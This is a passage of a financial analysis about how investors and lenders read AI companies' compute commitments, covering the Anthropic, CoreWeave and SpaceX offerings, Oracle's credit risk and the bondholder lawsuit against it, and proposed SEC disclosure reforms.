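Risk factors are more informative than the boilerplate many investors take them for, according to *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (John Campbell and colleagues, 2014). The study examined roughly 9,000 annual reports from 2005 to 2008, just after the SEC made the section compulsory in those reports. Riskier companies wrote more about risk and concentrated on the kinds they actually faced. Investors also seemed to use the information, since the disclosures were related to later share volatility and to company value. However, the companies were mostly established ones, and the study measured how much they wrote about a risk, which is a poor substitute for the amount of money involved.

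Too few AI companies have listed for anyone to repeat these studies on them.

### Whether investors treat notes like the balance sheet

Most compute commitments appear only in the notes to the financial statements, so it matters whether investors give a note the same weight as a recorded liability. This is hard to test fairly because companies usually record the more certain obligations and leave the less certain ones in the notes.

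*Disclosure Versus Recognition* (Michels, 2017) compares losses that companies recorded with losses they only described in a note. If a storm damages a factory just before the balance-sheet date, the company records the loss, but if the storm comes just after, the loss appears only in a note. Because the timing is luck, the two groups of losses should otherwise be similar. Investors reacted more strongly at first to the recorded losses and took longer to absorb the ones in the notes. Anthropic signed or enlarged many of its largest contracts after a balance-sheet date, so investors may be slow to absorb those too. The comparison is imperfect because a compute contract, unlike a storm loss, brings capacity in return.

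A study of leases is more encouraging. *Evidence that Market Participants Assess Recognized and Disclosed Items Similarly when Reliability is Not an Issue* (Brian Bratten, Preeti Choudhary and Katherine Schipper, 2013) found that leases on the balance sheet and operating leases, which companies could then leave in the notes, had a similar relationship with companies' cost of capital. However, companies had to publish a yearly schedule of their operating lease payments, so investors could work out the missing liability quite easily, which they often can't do for a compute contract.

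Investors can also be slow to notice changes in public documents. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared US companies' reports with their earlier ones. When a company had changed the wording a lot, its share price reacted little to the report's release, but its shares did worse over the following months. An investor who bet against those companies and bought the ones with few changes would have earned up to 1.88% a month more than expected for the risk. Anthropic's investors had many changes to find, because the company published several versions of its S-1 in less than a month.

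### Share prices after the offerings

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78 (Wheatley, *After Anthropic prices IPO higher than expected, shares shoot up 34%*, 2026). The first trade was at $111.50 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). The price then changed direction several times.

| 2026 | Anthropic's share price | Compared with $83 |
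| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, during trading | About $86 | +4% |
| Following week, lowest price | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |

The 20 November price comes from Nolan's *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading* (2026), and the last two prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The shares closed at another record on 3 December, according to *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), an article on the German site FinanzNachrichten.

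At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, so each dollar on the share price adds about $18 billion. The rise from $73.85 to $106.45 therefore added roughly $590 billion in about a week, slightly more than the present value of all the company's compute commitments discounted at 8%. The prospectus didn't change during that time, so new disclosure about the commitments can't explain the rise. AiSeek reports that the earlier fall came as technology shares declined more widely.

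Anthropic's first-day gain is also weak evidence that investors understood the commitments. The 17% rise was close to the average of about 19% for US offerings since 1980, according to Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida. The offering included only about one in twenty of Anthropic's shares, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company. Altman said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

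A high share price does not show what investors think of the contracts. One investor may pay $97 after studying them and concluding that compute will be scarce and Anthropic was wise to reserve so much, while another may pay the same without having read the notes.

Stan reports that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge. Investors understood that Anthropic had not spent all that money, or they would hardly have valued the company at $1.5 trillion. But newspapers had been explaining the charge for weeks, and compute commitments are much harder to summarise.

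Analysts disagreed about what it meant when Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price. One called the drop "the real price discovery", while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. Six days later, the shares were 28% above the offer price.

Investors in CoreWeave's offering seem to have read the prospectus and asked for a discount. The company hoped to sell its shares at $47 to $55 in March 2025, but sold fewer than planned at $40, after weeks of press coverage of its debt and its dependence on Microsoft. The shares then rose by nearly 350%, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Overhyped AI Computing Capacity After IPO, Suit Says* (2026). SueWallSt's *CoreWeave Investigation Notice* (2026) reports that they opened at $71.79 in mid-October 2026, 79% above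 the offer price but about 60% below the peak.

CoreWeave's lenders were more cautious than its shareholders. The company had to offer 9.625% interest on dollar notes in June 2026, when its early shareholders still had a large gain. Lenders get the same interest however well the company does, so they concentrate on what could go wrong, while shareholders may accept a high risk of failure for a chance at a very large profit. Bond yields are therefore a better indicator than share prices of whether investors think a company can meet its commitments.

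SpaceX fixed its offer price at $135 before its roadshow began, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), and received orders for about $250 billion of shares, compared with the $75 billion it wanted to sell. When it disclosed the Google compute contract on 5 June, the news could affect only how many shares investors ordered, not the price. The research firm Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half of the $1.77 trillion implied by the offer price. The shareholder group SOC Investment Group also warned investors about the company's valuation, transparency and governance, according to Law360's *Activist Warns SpaceX Investors Over Valuation, Governance*.

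### What lenders concluded about Oracle

Oracle has been a public company for decades, but the price of its debt is the clearest market measure of the risk in AI compute contracts. Oracle borrows heavily to build data centres, and OpenAI is by far their most important customer.

A credit default swap is a form of insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, a very critical analysis of Oracle's credit, reports that insuring Oracle's debt cost about 3% of the insured amount per year in November 2026, compared with less than 0.6% a year earlier. The price implies a rough yearly probability of default:

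probability of default ≈ cost of insurance / (1 − share of the debt recovered)

If lenders would recover 40% of their money, the price of insuring the company's debt implies that its annual probability of default rose from about 1% to 5%. The true figure is probably lower because sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking the risk, but a fivefold increase is still remarkable for such a large company.

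S&P cut Oracle's rating in July 2026 to one level above junk. 高, in *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, reported that banks had lent about $18 billion for a data centre in New Mexico and couldn't sell the loan to other investors as planned. The banks were quoting the loan at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, which implies a loss of $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, pointed out that Oracle's troubles matter to the wider economy because AI investment drives so much of US growth.

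Dubitsky argues that Oracle's rating should be about six levels lower because its debt and commitments are 9.3 times earnings. Dubitsky adds $300 billion of leases and equipment purchases to $135 billion of debt, which makes the total 3.2 times as large. If that addition explains the whole ratio, the debt alone would be about 2.9 times earnings, just inside the limit of 3 that Dubitsky gives for an investment-grade company. The rating therefore depends largely on how an analyst treats the commitments disclosed in the notes. Counting them in full is too harsh, because the new data centres should also bring in revenue, but ignoring the commitments would be worse.

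That revenue depends on OpenAI. 高 cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it took in between 2026 and 2030, even if its annual revenue rose from $36 billion to $350 billion. Oracle's backlog is now $664 billion. Dubitsky attributes about 45% of it to OpenAI, or about $300 billion, which matches the contract value newspapers reported in September 2025. Oracle still hasn't given a dollar figure for OpenAI's share, according to *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026).

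This pressure appears to have changed the contracts Oracle signs. In the quarter to August 2026, it booked more than $30 billion of new AI contracts, and Ehsan reports that most of these customers will pay in advance or bring their own hardware. Oracle can therefore borrow less to serve them. This is probably the best example so far of investors' reactions improving a company's commitments, although higher interest rates may have influenced Oracle more than its required disclosures did.

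### Buyers who don't read the prospectus

Individual investors got an unusually large part of these offerings. SpaceX set aside about 30% of its offering for them, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to Tech Times. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic offered them up to 20%. At the offer prices, that is about $22.5 billion of SpaceX shares and up to $16.3 billion of Anthropic's.

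Few of these buyers are likely to have studied the notes on leases. *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (Loughran and McDonald, 2017) found that investors requested the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times over the day of filing and the day after, excluding automated downloads. Anthropic's prospectus must have had far more readers, but many people will have relied on news articles instead.

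Index funds buy a company's shares because it joins an index, whatever its prospectus contains. Tech Times reported that the index compiler MSCI would add SpaceX within about ten trading days, and that funds with $5.79 trillion track MSCI's indexes. This was part of Warren's objection to the offering.

The effect on each saver would be small. Suppose the tradable shares of all the companies in an index are worth $60 trillion (an invented figure) and SpaceX's are worth $75 billion. SpaceX then makes up 0.125% of the index, and someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks it owns $125 of SpaceX. The effect on SpaceX's share price could be larger. Funds with $5.79 trillion would have to buy about $7.2 billion of its shares, almost a tenth of those available, and other investors could buy first, hoping to sell to the funds.

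Index investors normally rely on other investors to set a sensible price. That works better after a company has traded for a year than after two weeks, so making new companies wait longer before joining an index would be an improvement with little downside. Funds would miss some early gains but avoid buying at prices that have had little time to settle. The rise in Anthropic's share price in early December shows the problem. The company is due to join the Nasdaq 100, and nobody can tell how much of the rise came from investors buying ahead of that.

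### The Oracle bondholders' lawsuit

On 2 December 2026, Justice Andrew Borrok of the New York State Supreme Court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over $18 billion of notes that Oracle sold in September 2025. The Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan and other bondholders sued Oracle, its chairman Larry Ellison, two other executives and 16 banks.

Oracle sold the notes about two weeks after signing the $300 billion contract with OpenAI. It warned buyers that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". Seven weeks later, news emerged of another $38 billion of loans for data centres that would serve the contract. The bondholders say "may" was misleading because Oracle was already planning to borrow. In one version of their case, the *Complaint for Violations of the Securities Act of 1933* (2026), they also argue that Items 105 and 303 of Regulation S-K required Oracle to disclose those plans.

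The other part of the case is about Oracle's dependence on OpenAI. Oracle's backlog had jumped from about $138 billion to $455.3 billion in one quarter, which Oracle credited to "certain significant cloud contracts". The bondholders allege that about $300 billion of the backlog came from OpenAI. If so, OpenAI accounted for nearly 95% of the increase. According to Ehsan, who cites an account of the decision, the judge wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" about the jump.

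Bondholders can lose money even if Oracle makes every payment, because an existing bond is worth less when investors demand a higher yield. Oracle sold $3.5 billion of 30-year notes at 5.95%. If the market yield rose by one percentage point, those notes would lose about 12% of their value, or more than $400 million. The five-year notes would lose only about 4%. The bondholders say the notes began to trade at yields similar to those of lower-rated companies.

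Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Oracle declined to comment when the bondholders sued and had not commented on the ruling by the next day. Oracle has some good arguments. The OpenAI contract was public before the sale, so buyers could have known about it and its size. Oracle could also argue that it did not borrow the $38 billion. A developer called Vantage is building the two data centres, and if Vantage is the borrower, the loans may not be Oracle's "indebtedness" at all. Oracle would then be a tenant whose rent repays another company's debt, much like Anthropic with its chip vehicle.

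At this stage, a judge assumes that the facts the bondholders allege are true and asks whether the law would give them a claim, so the ruling doesn't decide whether they are right. As in any Section 11 claim, the bondholders don't have to prove that Oracle meant to mislead them. Both sides now exchange documents, which could reveal details of the OpenAI contract that Oracle has never published.

### CoreWeave's delays and the other cases

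A CoreWeave shareholder, Raymond Masaitis, filed the *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against the company and three executives on 12 January 2026. Masaitis accuses CoreWeave of overstating its ability to meet demand and understating the risk of relying on one data-centre supplier, according to KSF Counsel's *Archived Investigations* (2026).

On 10 November 2025, CoreWeave lowered its revenue forecast for the year and blamed delays at a data-centre developer. KTMC's *CoreWeave Securities Fraud Class Action Lawsuit*, a law firm's account of the shareholders' claim, says the chief executive revealed the next day that the delays affected more than one site, contrary to what the company had said earlier. According to RGRD Law's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class Action Lawsuit*, the shareholders also allege that the developer, Core Scientific, had flagged delays about nine months before CoreWeave lowered its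 forecast. If they can prove that, it would be the strongest part of their case.

CoreWeave can argue that it warned investors about its dependence on a few suppliers. It can also rely on the safe harbour, because it made these forecasts after its IPO.

| Case | Law | What investors have to show | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle bondholders, New York state court | Securities Act of 1933 | An important misstatement or omission in the offering documents | Judge refused to dismiss it on 2 December 2026 |
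| Oracle shareholders, Delaware federal court | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Also intent or recklessness | Filed in 2026 |
| CoreWeave shareholders, New Jersey federal court | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 | Also intent or recklessness | Filed in January 2026; the deadline to apply to lead the case has passed |

The two shareholder cases are much harder to win because the plaintiffs must show intent. A federal judge in California dismissed a suit against the server maker Super Micro, at least for now, because the allegations were too vague, as Law360 reported in *Super Micro Fraud Suit Dismissed Over Vague Allegations*. That case concerned an earlier accounting settlement, but the CoreWeave shareholders will also have to specify what managers knew and when.

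Section 11 of the Securities Act wouldn't help CoreWeave's IPO buyers recover damages, because the shares were trading far above the $40 offering price when Masaitis sued. For the same reason, courts are unlikely to examine Anthropic's prospectus while its shares trade above $83. A poor disclosure can go years without a court examining it if the share price stays high.

On 10 December 2025, Oracle raised its forecast of capital spending for the financial year by about $15 billion, and its shares fell 11% the next day, according to BFA Law's *All New Cases & Investigations*. The fall is part of the Oracle shareholders' case, *Barrows v. Oracle*. Oracle published its quarterly results at the same time, so the spending wasn't the only news. Still, investors seem to react quickly when a company gives them one clear number.

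### Proposals for better disclosure

Some people think the present rules are enough. Without a standard table, Anthropic still published its total commitments, its minimum payments and many of its contracts. Lenders became much more cautious about Oracle even though it never disclosed OpenAI's share of its backlog. A new rule that companies could satisfy with boilerplate would probably also make prospectuses less useful, since Hanley and Hoberg's results suggest that adding standard wording can have that effect.

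But Anthropic chose to give most of those details, and another company could leave them out. A required table of commitments would make companies use the same definitions. It would need separate rows for minimum payments, contracts the company can cancel, contracts that depend on a supplier's financing, leases that haven't started, and guarantees. For the SpaceX agreements, the table would show both the maximum Anthropic could pay and the much smaller amount it must pay. Companies already need these figures to manage their cash, so most of the extra work would be deciding which row a complicated contract belongs in.

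A rule could also require suppliers to name any customer that makes up more than 10% of their backlog. The current 10% rule covers only revenue and doesn't require a name. Customers would lose some confidentiality, and a named customer might find it harder to negotiate with other suppliers, but the press usually reports the customer's name when contracts are this large. If such a rule had existed in 2025, Oracle's bondholders would have had little to dispute on this point.

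The SEC could also require sensitivity figures for important assumptions, such as the useful life of chips. Companies already must publish similar figures for interest rates, exchange rates and commodity prices. In *The Effect of Mandated Market Risk Disclosures on Trading Volume Sensitivity to Interest Rate, Exchange Rate, and Commodity Price Movements*, Thomas Linsmeier and colleagues (2002) found that after companies began publishing these figures, changes in those rates and prices caused less trading in their shares, which suggests that investors were less uncertain about the effects.

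Companies would worry about lawsuits over such figures, and might choose only mild scenarios. The SEC could avoid both problems by setting the scenarios itself and protecting the results from lawsuits. It has already given such protection to the existing market-risk figures by extending the safe harbour to them, even in IPOs.

Recording every compute commitment as a liability would be the most drastic change. Anthropic would add about $572 billion to its balance sheet at an 8% discount rate, along with an asset of similar size for capacity that its suppliers may not have built. Companies with loan covenants based on total liabilities might breach them without signing anything new. The study by Bratten and colleagues suggests that investors don't need the commitments recorded as liabilities if the notes let them calculate the amount reliably, so a payment table would bring most of the benefit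 with much smaller drawbacks.

The SEC could also restore its old table requirement without waiting for a new accounting standard. But its review of Regulation S-K is moving toward requiring less disclosure, so for now investors may have to insist that companies provide a table before they buy shares.
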